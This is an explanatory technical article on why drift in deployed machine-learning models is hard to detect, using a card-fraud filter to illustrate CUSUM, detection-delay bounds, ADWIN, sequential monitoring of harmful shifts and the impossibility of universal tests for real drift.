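# Why it is hard to detect drift in deployed machine-learning models

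## What drift is and what a detector must decide

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases whose answers are not yet known. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones, but they tend to stop doing so eventually, for example because customers change their habits or a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers call such a change drift, or concept drift. Drift is hard to notice because the model keeps producing predictions in the same format and at the same speed, even though more of them may be wrong.

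Teams that run models therefore attach drift detectors to them. A drift detector reads the incoming data and raises an alarm when the underlying distribution appears to have changed. The idea comes from factory quality control, where engineers charted measurements against control limits decades before anyone deployed a classifier.

### A filter for card payments

Card fraud is a useful running example because payment companies often learn late whether a payment was fraudulent. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how one such company looks for fraud. A classifier scores every authorised payment for how likely it is to be fraudulent, using information such as the amount, the place and the cardholder's usual spending. Investigators have time to phone only a few cardholders a day, so they check the payments with the highest scores first. The company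 learns about other frauds when cardholders notice and dispute them. After a set period, such as a month, it counts all remaining undisputed payments as genuine, including any fraud that nobody noticed.

The waiting time varies. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the system it studied, the company had blocked about 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. Payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

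The payments, in order of arrival, form a data stream. Each has an input X (the features that the classifier reads) and a label Y, the correct answer, here "fraud" or "genuine". At any moment a joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label, and drift is a change over time in that distribution. It has two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of incoming payments. P(Y|X) is the rule that links inputs to answers, in this case the fraction of payments with given features that are fraudulent. A change in P(Y|X) is called real drift, or concept shift. A change in P(X) is called virtual drift, also known as covariate shift when P(Y|X) stays fixed.

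*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference between real and virtual drift with the example of someone who reads property news. While the reader is looking for an apartment, articles on dwellings are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. Once the reader has bought a home and starts planning a holiday, the articles on holiday homes become relevant instead. This is real drift, because the reader's interests have changed even though the same articles keep coming. If the news portal hires an editor with a different writing style, the drift is virtual, because the articles change but the reader's interests don't.

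Unlike the previous two definitions, the definition of harmful drift involves the model. Drift is harmful if it raises the deployed model's error by more than a stated tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write this condition as R_T > R_S + ε, where R_S is the expected error on data like the training data, R_T is the expected error in deployment and ε is the tolerance. They argue that an alarm should depend on this condition and that a monitor can ignore benign changes.

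A toy fraud filter shows how the three notions differ. Suppose payments are either ordinary or odd. The filter passes every ordinary payment and flags every odd one, so its errors are fraudulent ordinary payments and genuine odd ones. The tolerance is two percentage points.

| Situation | Share of odd payments | Fraud among ordinary | Fraud among odd | Filter's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 10% | 2% | 80% | 3.8% |
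| Virtual drift, harmless | 5% | 2% | 80% | 2.9% |
| Virtual drift, harmful | 30% | 2% | 80% | 7.4% |
| Real drift, harmless | 10% | 2% | 90% | 2.8% |
| Real drift, harmful | 10% | 6% | 80% | 7.4% |

(The fraud rates are wildly inflated to keep the arithmetic short. Fraud made up around 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025).)

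In the second and third rows, the rule is constant and only the mix changes. In the last two, the mix is constant, so a monitor that looks only at inputs has no change to detect. The error of a fixed model depends only on these two factors, so harmful drift requires a change in at least one of them, and either alone can cause it. The last row resembles a kind of fraud that the European Banking Authority says is rising, in which a thief manipulates customers into sending the money themselves. Such a payment can look much like any other that the customer makes.

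Purely real or purely virtual drift is rarer than textbook examples suggest. A December rush of genuine shopping changes the mix of payments, which is virtual drift, but unless fraud grows in proportion, it also lowers the fraction of fraud among the busiest kinds of payment, which is a change in P(Y|X). The terminology is also inconsistent. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found that researchers use several names for the same type of drift and the same name for several types. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in their survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give holiday spending as an example of real drift and new fraud tactics as an example of virtual drift, roughly the reverse of what their own definitions imply.

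### Drift over time, and the single strange payment

Drift also differs in its timing. It is abrupt when one distribution suddenly replaces another, as when a gang starts using a new method overnight. It is gradual when the change takes longer. Gama and colleagues divide gradual drift into incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states, as when a sensor wears out, and gradual drift in a narrower sense, in which the old and new distributions alternate until only the new one remains. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as happens on weekends and in holiday seasons. The timing affects which past data a detector should compare new data with. For example, a December payment looks unusual beside November's payments but normal beside those of the previous December.

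Drift is a change in the distribution of payments, not a property of any one payment. If a cardholder who has never spent more than €200 buys a grand piano at three in the morning, that payment is an outlier and may well deserve a phone call, but the distribution need not have changed. A bank that handles a million payments a day should expect a one-in-a-million payment about once a day. The distribution can also change without any unusual payments, as in the third row of the table, where every payment is of a familiar kind and only the proportions are new.

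Drift is a property of distributions, which cannot be observed directly. At each instant, the stream supplies at most one data point. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) states that a single data point does not carry enough information to infer the overall distribution. A detector therefore has to pool neighbouring data points and treat them as if they came from one distribution, which is only approximately true while the distribution is changing.

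### Two windows and a threshold

A window is a run of consecutive data points that a detector treats as one sample. Almost every detector compares two windows. Lu and colleagues divide the procedure into four stages. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) do the same in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, but name the stages slightly differently.

For the fraud filter, the team might pick a reference window, such as the payments from the month before deployment, and a recent window, such as the last 10,000 payments. It reduces each window to a statistic, such as the share of odd payments, a histogram of amounts or the filter's error rate, and measures the difference between the two statistics. It then tests whether chance alone could easily produce a difference that large, and the detector raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Lu and colleagues consider this test essential,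 because two samples from the same distribution will always differ a little.

If 10% of payments are odd, the share in a window of 100 typically varies by about three percentage points by chance, compared with 0.3 points in a window of 10,000. Longer windows therefore give steadier figures, but they take longer to fill and mix old payments with new ones. The reference window can stay fixed or slide along behind the recent one. A sliding reference keeps up with seasonal changes, but it also makes slow drift harder to detect, because both windows move together and the difference between them stays small.

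The choice of statistic determines which kinds of drift a detector can find. The share of odd payments needs no labels and is available within seconds. The error rate is a more direct measure of harm, but it needs labels, which take weeks to arrive for most payments, so its "recent" window is out of date. Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) highlights the cases that a model rejects. If the bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the customer was honest.

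### False alarms and delays

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no change of the relevant kind has happened. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes, so longer is better. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm for it. Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a change has happened.

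Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the normal share of odd payments is known to be 10%, and the detector checks successive blocks of 10,000 payments and raises an alarm when the share in a block exceeds 10.6%. Without drift, about one block in 44 exceeds that threshold by chance, so the average run length is roughly 440,000 payments. At a million payments a day, the team gets more than two false alarms daily. Raising the threshold to 10.9% cuts that to about one a week. If the true share then rises to 10.9%, the lower threshold would detect the change in 83% of blocks, after 12,000 payments on average, while the higher one detects it in only half of them, after an average of 20,000.

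*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same tension on a simulated stream of noisy measurements whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The change is invisible to the eye, but a detector that accumulates evidence over time catches it 60 observations later. With half the threshold, the detector would have reacted sooner to such a change, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112. Xie and colleagues note that 60 observations take two months if measurements are daily and one second if a sensor takes 60 readings a second. For the fraud filter's error rate, the delay also includes the wait for labels.

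There are two common ways to guarantee few false alarms. A guaranteed average run length limits how often false alarms occur but accepts that they will occur eventually. A stricter guarantee keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the monitor runs. Podkopaev and Ramdas start from this stricter guarantee, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also adopt it in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

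In streams whose distribution may keep changing, both papers apply the tolerance to the average error since monitoring began, which reacts slowly. If the toy filter runs at 3.8% error for 100 days and then jumps to 7.4%, the average takes another 125 days to pass 5.8%, even if the error is known exactly. To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any test does.

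### How far apart two distributions are

Drift comes in sizes, and two measures of size recur throughout the field.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcomes in common. In the third row of the table, the share of odd payments goes from 10% to 30%. The probability that a payment is odd therefore rises by 0.2, and no other event's probability changes by more, so the distance between the two input distributions is 0.2. At this distance, someone who sees one payment, equally likely to come from the old mix or the new, can guess which mix it came from correctly at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

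Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how quickly evidence builds up. Each payment contributes the natural logarithm of the probability of its kind under the new mix divided by its probability under the old one. An odd payment contributes ln(0.3/0.1), or about +1.10, in favour of the new mix, and an ordinary one contributes ln(0.7/0.9), or about −0.25. If the new mix is the true one, the divergence is the average contribution per payment, 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15. After 30 payments the total averages about 4.6, which corresponds to odds of 100 to 1 that the mix has changed, for someone who began at even odds.

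The two measures can disagree sharply. If 1% of payments start coming from a type of digital wallet that did not exist before, total variation distance is at least 0.01 and may be exactly that. The divergence of the new mix from the old is infinite, because a single such payment proves the change. Divergence also depends on direction. With the old mix as the true one, the figure in the example is about 0.12.

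### Has anything changed, is the model worse, should someone act?

Monitoring tools tend to combine these three questions. The first, whether the distribution has changed, concerns only the data. The second, whether the change harms the model's performance, also depends on the model and requires labels or some substitute for them. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) separates these two questions because distributions shift constantly in practice and many of the shifts do little damage. An alarm about a harmless change in holiday shopping is correct if a team is asking the first question, but a false alarm if it is asking the second.

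The third question is whether retraining is worth the cost. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) opens with a fraud model whose error rate climbs five percent over an afternoon, and asks whether the team should retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence or wait for the scheduled refresh. Statistics alone cannot settle this, because the answer also depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well the model will perform in future, as *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out. The fraud filter's team might be certain that a December rush is hurting the model and still be right not to retrain, because most of December's labels will arrive in January, when the rush is over.

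Retraining can also be the wrong remedy. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) treat retraining, alerting a human and going back to an earlier version of the model as separate responses, each with its own trigger and cost. They worry mainly about corrupted data. If a software update starts recording amounts in cents instead of euros, the filter's error rate may jump just as it would under real drift, and retraining on those records will fit the model to faulty data.

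Each of the next eight cases isolates one difficulty. In the first, every label arrives immediately, so the only difficulty is knowing how long a detector must wait before it can treat a rise in the error rate as real.

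## A rising error rate when every label arrives: how long any detector must wait

Suppose the payment company learned at once whether each payment was fraudulent. The filter's record would then be a stream of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every wrong prediction, and the company would only have to notice when the ones became more frequent. This is the easiest case in drift detection, because the stream measures harm directly and has no gaps. But a detector may still need thousands of labels to tell a real rise from chance, and statisticians have worked out how many it needs. The examples below assume that the filter is wrong on 5% of payments before anything changes and, until the last part of the section, that its errors are independent of one another.

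### A running total of evidence

The standard procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Its user has to specify the error rate before the change and the error rate after it. For a rise from 5% to 10%, it works like this:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each wrong prediction, add ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.693.
3. After each correct prediction, add ln(0.90/0.95), or about −0.054.
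4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Each step adds the logarithm of a ratio to the total: the probability of the latest result after the change, divided by its probability before the change. It therefore takes 13 correct predictions to cancel one error. While the error rate is 5%, the total loses about 0.017 per prediction on average, so it stays near zero. At 10%, it gains about 0.021 per prediction on average and climbs towards the threshold. This average gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new error distribution from the old one.

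Without the reset in step 4, 100,000 predictions with no change in the error rate would lower the total to about −1,670, and after a change it would need some 81,000 predictions to get back to zero. With the reset, the total always equals the evidence for a change at the most likely past moment. Xie and colleagues describe this as plugging in an estimate of the unknown change point.

### The floor on the delay

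Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain how Gary Lorden turned this procedure into a theory. No detector with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, so Lorden judged detectors by their worst case: the longest expected delay over all change points and all histories before the change. In 1971 he showed that, as the average run length grows, the best achievable worst-case delay approaches

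delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. He also showed that CUSUM achieves it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result, that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at any average run length, as long as its threshold is set to give that run length.

The formula can be explained with a simpler test that starts at one payment and adds up the evidence from there. If nothing changes, the probability that its total ever reaches a threshold a is at most e^(−a). CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a test at every payment and raising an alarm as soon as any of them reaches the threshold. Lorden proved that if each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the combined procedure has an average run length of at least 1/α. A threshold of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, therefore guarantees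 an average run length of at least one million. After the change, each label adds D to the total on average, so the total takes about 13.8/D labels to reach the threshold.

A more sophisticated detector could not do much better. Data that are e^k times as probable after a change as before it will still turn up occasionally when nothing has changed, and more often when k is smaller. A detector that raised an alarm at k = 5 would be responding to patterns only about 150 times rarer in unchanged data than in changed data, which would produce far too many false alarms in a stream of a million payments.

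Statisticians measure this evidence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up, and estimates that its 33 measurements supply about 3.5 nats per token (a word or piece of a word). When the fraud filter's error rate rises from 5% to 6%, each label supplies only about 0.001 nats.

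| Rise in error rate | Nats per label | Delay by the formula | Delay of a tuned CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 5.5% | 0.00026 | 54,000 labels | 18,000 labels |
| 5% to 6% | 0.00099 | 13,900 labels | 5,900 labels |
| 5% to 10% | 0.0207 | 670 labels | 420 labels |

Both delay columns are for an average run length of one million payments. They differ because the formula is exact only in the limit of very long run lengths. For the rise to 6%, a threshold of 13.8 gives an average run length of around a billion, because tests that start at neighbouring payments share nearly all their data and tend to raise false alarms together. A team that wants one false alarm per million payments can halve the threshold to about 6.9. The last column estimates the resulting delay by treating the running total as a continuous random walk. By Moustakides's theorem, this column is approximately the shortest possible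 delay, and the formula is a conservative estimate.

Small rises in the error rate take many labels to detect. For these, D is close to the square of the rise divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the original error rate, so halving the rise roughly quadruples the formula's delay. Making false alarms rarer lengthens the delay much less. A thousandfold reduction would only about double the tuned CUSUM's delay for the rise to 6%, to 13,000 labels.

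### When the size of the change is unknown

The table makes the detector look faster than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the team knew the new error rate in advance. Suppose the team designs its CUSUM for a rise to 10%, but the rate rises only to 6%. The running total still falls by about 0.009 per prediction on average, so only an unlucky cluster of errors can push it over the threshold. That takes about 30,000 labels, five times as many as a CUSUM designed for 6% would need. The opposite mistake adds less delay. A CUSUM designed for 6% detects a rise to 10% after about 760 labels, compared with 420 for one designed for 10%. It therefore makes sense to design for the smallest rise that the team would care about.

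Another option is to estimate the size of the change from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio version of CUSUM does this by comparing every possible size and starting point, and it raises an alarm when the best-fitting combination passes a threshold. Lorden showed that its delay follows the same formula in the limit, whatever the size of the change. At practical run lengths, though, the threshold has to be higher, because testing more sizes makes a good fit by chance more likely. With 6% as the smallest rise of interest, an inequality that Bartroff and Tartakovsky quote from Lorden raises the threshold that guarantees an average run length of one million from 13.8 to about 24. They call that inequality "usually overly pessimistic", so the increase needed is probably smaller.

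The generalised version also needs more computation. Ordinary CUSUM stores one number, whereas the generalised version usually has to go back over past data at every step. Xie and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to consider only starting points within a recent window.

### Small groups and late labels

A change that affects only some customers is diluted in the overall error rate. Suppose errors double from 5% to 10% in one country that supplies a tenth of the payments. The overall rate rises to 5.5%, so a CUSUM on all payments needs about 18,000 labels to detect the change. If the country supplied a fiftieth of the payments, the overall rate would rise to 5.1%, and the CUSUM would need about 160,000 labels.

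If there are ten countries of equal size, the team can run a separate CUSUM for each. With an average run length of one million of its own labels, each country's detector raises a false alarm once in ten million payments, so the ten together raise about one per million, as before. The affected country's detector needs 420 labels, which arrive within 4,200 payments, more than four times as fast as a single detector for all payments. This works only if the team has grouped the payments in a way that separates the affected ones from the rest. If the fraud affects one type of shop in every country, separate national detectors are worse than a single one.

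Late labels add directly to the delay. At a million payments a day, 5,900 labels cover less than nine minutes of traffic. If every label takes 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes about 30 days and nine minutes after the change, and a better detector can shorten only the nine minutes. Over those 30 days, the one-percentage-point rise in the error rate produces about 300,000 additional errors.

If labelling is slow because it is expensive, the number of labels matters again. A team that checks a random sample of 100 payments a day needs 59 days to collect 5,900 labels. Zhang and colleagues try to get a more precise estimate of the error rate from such a sample. They have another model guess the labels of the unchecked payments, then use the checked ones to estimate the bias in those guesses and subtract it. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, but it is more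 precise than the sample alone only if the guesses are reasonably good. A detector that tracks errors cannot work without any labels.

How quickly a label arrives can also depend on what the label is. In the fraud system, disputes come in before the company counts undisputed payments as genuine, so the first labels for any day's payments are nearly all frauds. An error rate computed from them would look very high even if nothing had changed, so the team has to compare days whose labels are equally complete.

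### Slow drift

So far we have assumed that the error rate jumps. Suppose instead that it rises gradually, by one percentage point per 100,000 predictions. The team compares two adjacent windows of n predictions each and raises an alarm when their error rates differ by three standard errors.

The midpoints of the windows are n predictions apart, so if the error rate rises by s per prediction, the expected difference between the windows is s × n. The standard error of that difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Longer windows help twice over, because they increase the difference and reduce the noise. The two sides balance when

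s × n = 3 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

which gives

n = (3 × √(2p(1 − p)) / s)^(2/3)

With p = 0.05 and s = 0.0000001, n is about 44,000. The error rate rises by 0.88 percentage points over the 88,000 predictions in the two windows, but the expected difference between the window averages is only 0.44 points. That difference equals the threshold of three standard errors, so the detector has a 50% chance of raising an alarm. For an 84% chance, each window needs about 53,000 predictions.

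The exponent of two thirds means that if drift is ten times slower, the windows must be about 4.6 times longer, roughly 204,000 predictions each. The error rate rises less in that time, by about 0.41 points across both windows. But the filter runs at a raised error rate for much longer, so it makes more extra errors before the drift is detected, about 840 instead of 390.

If the team knows from long experience that the original error rate was 5%, it can compare the recent error rate with that figure instead of with the rate in the window just before. The expected difference then reaches three standard errors about 52,000 predictions after the drift begins, instead of 88,000. The wait still follows the two-thirds law, but with a smaller constant.

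### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Many teams run an ordinary significance test on the latest data every day instead of using CUSUM or carefully sized windows. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Each repeat of the test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated repeated testing on streams of 100 random numbers whose true mean was always zero. They tested whether the mean was zero after the 20th number and after each later one, making 81 tests per stream. At the 5% level, about 23% of the streams produced at least one false alarm. If each test had used separate data, the figure would have been 1 − 0.95^81, or 98%. It was lower because each test reused the data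 from the one before, but a false alarm still becomes certain if testing continues indefinitely. Testing many quantities each day makes false alarms more likely still.

Making each test stricter can keep the error probabilities of all the looks within the intended total, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show why this can be wasteful. One scheme gives half of the total to the first look, a quarter to the second and so on. If the total is 10%, the tenth look is allowed only about 0.01%. In their simulation, with a look after every 25 observations, the margin of error under this scheme never narrowed as data came in, because the stricter standard at each look cancelled the benefit of the new data. The margin did narrow under a scheme whose allowances fell more slowly, but that scheme was still less precise than a method designed for continuous monitoring. Such corrections don't account for the fact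 that each look reuses most of the data from the previous one.

Ackerman and colleagues instead use a family of detectors called change point models. At each new observation, the detector splits the past at every possible point, compares the data before and after each split, and keeps the largest difference. Its threshold rises over time so that the chance of a false alarm at the next observation, given none so far, stays the same. This fixes the average run length directly. They also warn that published detectors often look reliable because researchers tested them on short streams. One false alarm per 100 observations may pass unnoticed in an experiment but would be unworkable in a service that retrains its model after every alarm.

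### A window that chooses its own length

The slow-drift calculation depended on a window length suited to the speed of the drift, but the team rarely knows that speed. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) works without the team having to choose a window length. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007, and it has become one of the most widely used drift detectors.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent results that grows by one with each new label. At each step it considers the ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops old results until no such cut remains, and the shrinking of the window serves as the alarm. In the basic version the limit is

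√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the length of the whole window and δ is a probability that the user chooses. The factor n inside the logarithm corrects for the many possible cuts. In practice, ADWIN stores summaries of blocks of data and checks only the cuts between blocks, so its memory grows with the logarithm of the window's length.

ADWIN has two guarantees. If the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at any given step is at most δ. If some cut separates two parts whose true averages differ by more than twice the limit, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. The first guarantee applies to each step separately, so a team that wants about one false alarm per million labels has to set δ to around one in a million.

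This guarantee makes detection much slower. Suppose the window holds a million results at 5% errors when the rate rises to 6%. With that δ, the expected difference reaches the basic limit only after about 170,000 new labels, compared with 5,900 for a CUSUM that knows both rates. Much of the gap arises because the basic limit has to hold for any stream of numbers between 0 and 1, including ones far noisier than a 5% error rate. A version that uses the observed variance reduces the wait to the low tens of thousands of labels. Under slow, steady drift, the window settles at a length that follows the two-thirds law, and nobody has to specify the speed of the drift.

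### Alarms only for harmful change

With enough data, a detector can find a change of any size. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 94.99%. A sensitive monitor will eventually report this drop, which is real but too small to matter. The remedy is to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, instead of whether it has fallen at all.

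Podkopaev and Ramdas do this by comparing two bounds. Before deployment, they calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error rate, using labelled examples that the model has not seen. After deployment, they calculate a lower bound on the current error rate and update it with every new label, or with every batch if labels arrive late. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

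The lower bound has to be valid at every look simultaneously. One way to get such a bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that each prediction will be wrong. To test whether the error rate is at most 7%, the monitor sets odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 7%. If the true rate is 7% or less, the bets do not favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. If the gambler does reach €20, the monitor can rule out a rate of 7% or less. With a separate gambler for each candidate rate, the lower bound is the smallest rate not yet ruled out. The 5% limit holds however long the betting continues, so the team can look as often as it likes.

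Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them visibly changed the inputs but did not consistently trigger the alarm.

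They also tried a rival approach, conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence against the hypothesis that the data points are independent draws from one distribution. In simulations of slow drift, the martingales responded in much the same way to harmless and harmful drift. They also failed to detect a shift that had happened before monitoring began, since data that come steadily from the wrong distribution are still consistent with one another. A comparison with the error rate before deployment can detect such a shift.

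The weak point of the two-bound method is the estimate of normal performance. With 1,000 labelled examples, the upper bound in one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate. With a tolerance of five points, the monitor would typically need to establish a rise of about 7.5 points before raising an alarm. A six-point rise would exceed the tolerance but might never trigger an alarm. More labels from deployment would not help, because they would not make the estimate of normal performance more precise.

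Starting a new test at every time point prevents earlier data from diluting a late change in the running average. By Lorden's argument, the combined monitor's average run length, meaning the expected time before a false alarm, is at least 1/δ, where δ is each test's probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related detector for harmful shifts and finds that the detection delay is shorter when the model's error rises more.

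Heinrichs instead tracks the current level of performance with a smooth curve fitted to recent measurements. The monitor raises an alarm when the curve differs from the baseline by more than the tolerance plus a margin for noise. It also flags unexplained improvements, which Heinrichs reasons a team should want to investigate too. Relying on recent data avoids the dilution, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds only approximately, for large amounts of data over a fixed period, and the proof assumes that performance changes smoothly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee holds for any amount of data, but it requires independent observations.

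### Errors that come in clusters

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for fraud. When a gang finds a method that the filter misses, it uses the method on many cards within hours, so one error makes another more likely. These clustered errors carry less information about the error rate than the same number of independent errors would.

Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's theory to such data in 1998. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula still holds if the evidence per label settles to a stable long-run average, which then replaces D. CUSUM still achieves the best delay in the limit if it scores each result by its probability given all earlier results. But the simple running total generally no longer works, so Lai proposed a version that searches a sliding window of possible change points. The team also needs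 a roughly correct model of how errors cluster, both before and after the change.

Heinrichs needs only one number, the long-run variance, which adds the correlations between errors at all distances in time to the ordinary variance. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, those two apart 0.25, those three apart 0.125, and so on. The long-run variance is then three times the ordinary variance, so the team needs three times as many labels for the same precision. If it ignores the clustering, its threshold of three standard errors is actually only 1.7 standard errors, and about one comparison in 24 will indicate a rise in errors when nothing has changed, instead of one in 740.

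## Telling a changed rule from changed inputs: the 2023 theorem of Hinder and colleagues

A detector that tracks errors can show that a model has got worse, but not why. The toy fraud filter's error rose from 3.8% to 7.4% both when odd payments became more common and when fraud among ordinary payments increased. The stream of zeros and ones looks the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only this stream cannot tell virtual drift from real drift, however many labels it collects.

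Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, ask whether any detector can distinguish a changed rule (real drift) from changed inputs. They call a detector universal if, given enough data, its probability of a false alarm on the worst stream without drift is lower than its probability of an alarm on the hardest stream with drift. They conclude that universal detectors exist for drift in general but not for real drift, and that a model's error is an unreliable sign of real drift.

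### Any drift: do the data depend on time?

Suppose the team writes the arrival time next to every payment. If the distribution of payments never changes, the time carries no information about the payment, so the two are statistically independent. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, proved that the reverse also holds, apart from some technical exceptions: if the distribution changes, payments and times are dependent. Detecting drift is therefore the same problem as testing for independence, which statisticians know how to do:

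1. Calculate a measure of the dependence between payments and arrival times.
2. Shuffle the times at random among the payments and calculate the measure again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 999 shuffled results.
4. Raise an alarm if the original result is among the 50 highest of the 1,000.

If there is no drift and payments are independent of one another, every assignment of times to payments is equally probable. The original result then has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50, whatever the distribution of payments. If the measure also responds to every form of dependence between payments and time, the detector is universal. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves a strong version of this, showing that some independence tests keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen level at every sample size and still make only finitely many mistakes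 as data keep arriving.

*Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)* (2020), by Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, presents a detector built on this idea. It uses one window instead of two, which helps it detect regular cycles. If payments follow a daily cycle, two windows of exactly 24 hours have the same distribution, so comparing them does not reveal the cycle. An independence test on a single window can find it, although the team may not want an alarm about it. A "universal" detector is guaranteed to succeed only with enough data, and the amount needed can grow steeply with the number of features.

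### A changed rule: no two payments are alike

Real drift is a change in P(Y|X). Hinder and colleagues prove that a stream has no real drift exactly when the label and the arrival time are conditionally independent given the input. A test for real drift therefore has to check whether the arrival time helps to predict the label when the input is already known. Their definition ignores inputs that occur only before or only after a change, because nobody can observe a new rule for payments that no longer happen.

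The test is easy for the toy filter because there are only two kinds of payment. The team can shuffle arrival times among the ordinary payments and, separately, among the odd ones. If fraud among ordinary payments has gone from 2% to 6%, the test will detect it, and a change in the mix won't affect the result. But a real payment has an exact amount, a place and a spending history, and probably no other payment shares all of them. Each group then contains only one payment, so the team can't shuffle arrival times within it.

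Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no method can avoid this problem in general. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every continuous distribution in which the rule is constant, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given change of rule, however large the change or the sample. It therefore does no better than a detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time.

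The proof works by disguising a changed rule as changed inputs. Imagine a stream in which the fraud rate jumps from 2% to 6% for every input. Now imagine another stream, in which one input is the time since the cardholder's last payment, measured with absurd precision. Its thirtieth decimal is always even before a certain date and always odd afterwards. In this stream, payments with an even digit have always had a fraud rate of 2%, and those with an odd digit 6%. The rule is constant and only the inputs have changed, but a test that doesn't look at the thirtieth decimal cannot distinguish the two streams. It has to raise alarms equally often on both, and on the disguised one it may do so at most 5% of the time. A test that does check the thirtieth decimal can be fooled with a later one. (The thirtieth decimal comes from He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional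 Independence Testing In Practice*; Shah and Peters work with binary digits.)

This rules out a universal detector for real drift. Such a detector's power against every real drift would have to exceed its worst false-alarm probability, but Shah and Peters's theorem shows that no detector can achieve this for even one real drift. Their proof treats arrival times as random, whereas many detectors compare two windows of fixed length. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved the same result for two samples of fixed size, such as 10,000 labelled payments from before a date and 10,000 from after it.

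Many practical tests guarantee only that, for each particular stream, the false-alarm probability will eventually settle at 5% or less. They don't give a sample size by which this must have happened for all streams. Sutherland proved that even this weaker guarantee rules out a universal test, because any test that has it will face some real drift against which its power stays barely above 5% in the long run. Sutherland also constructs a test with the weaker guarantee that eventually detects every dependence stronger than a threshold chosen in advance, but nobody can say in general how much data it needs before its false-alarm probability settles at 5% or less.

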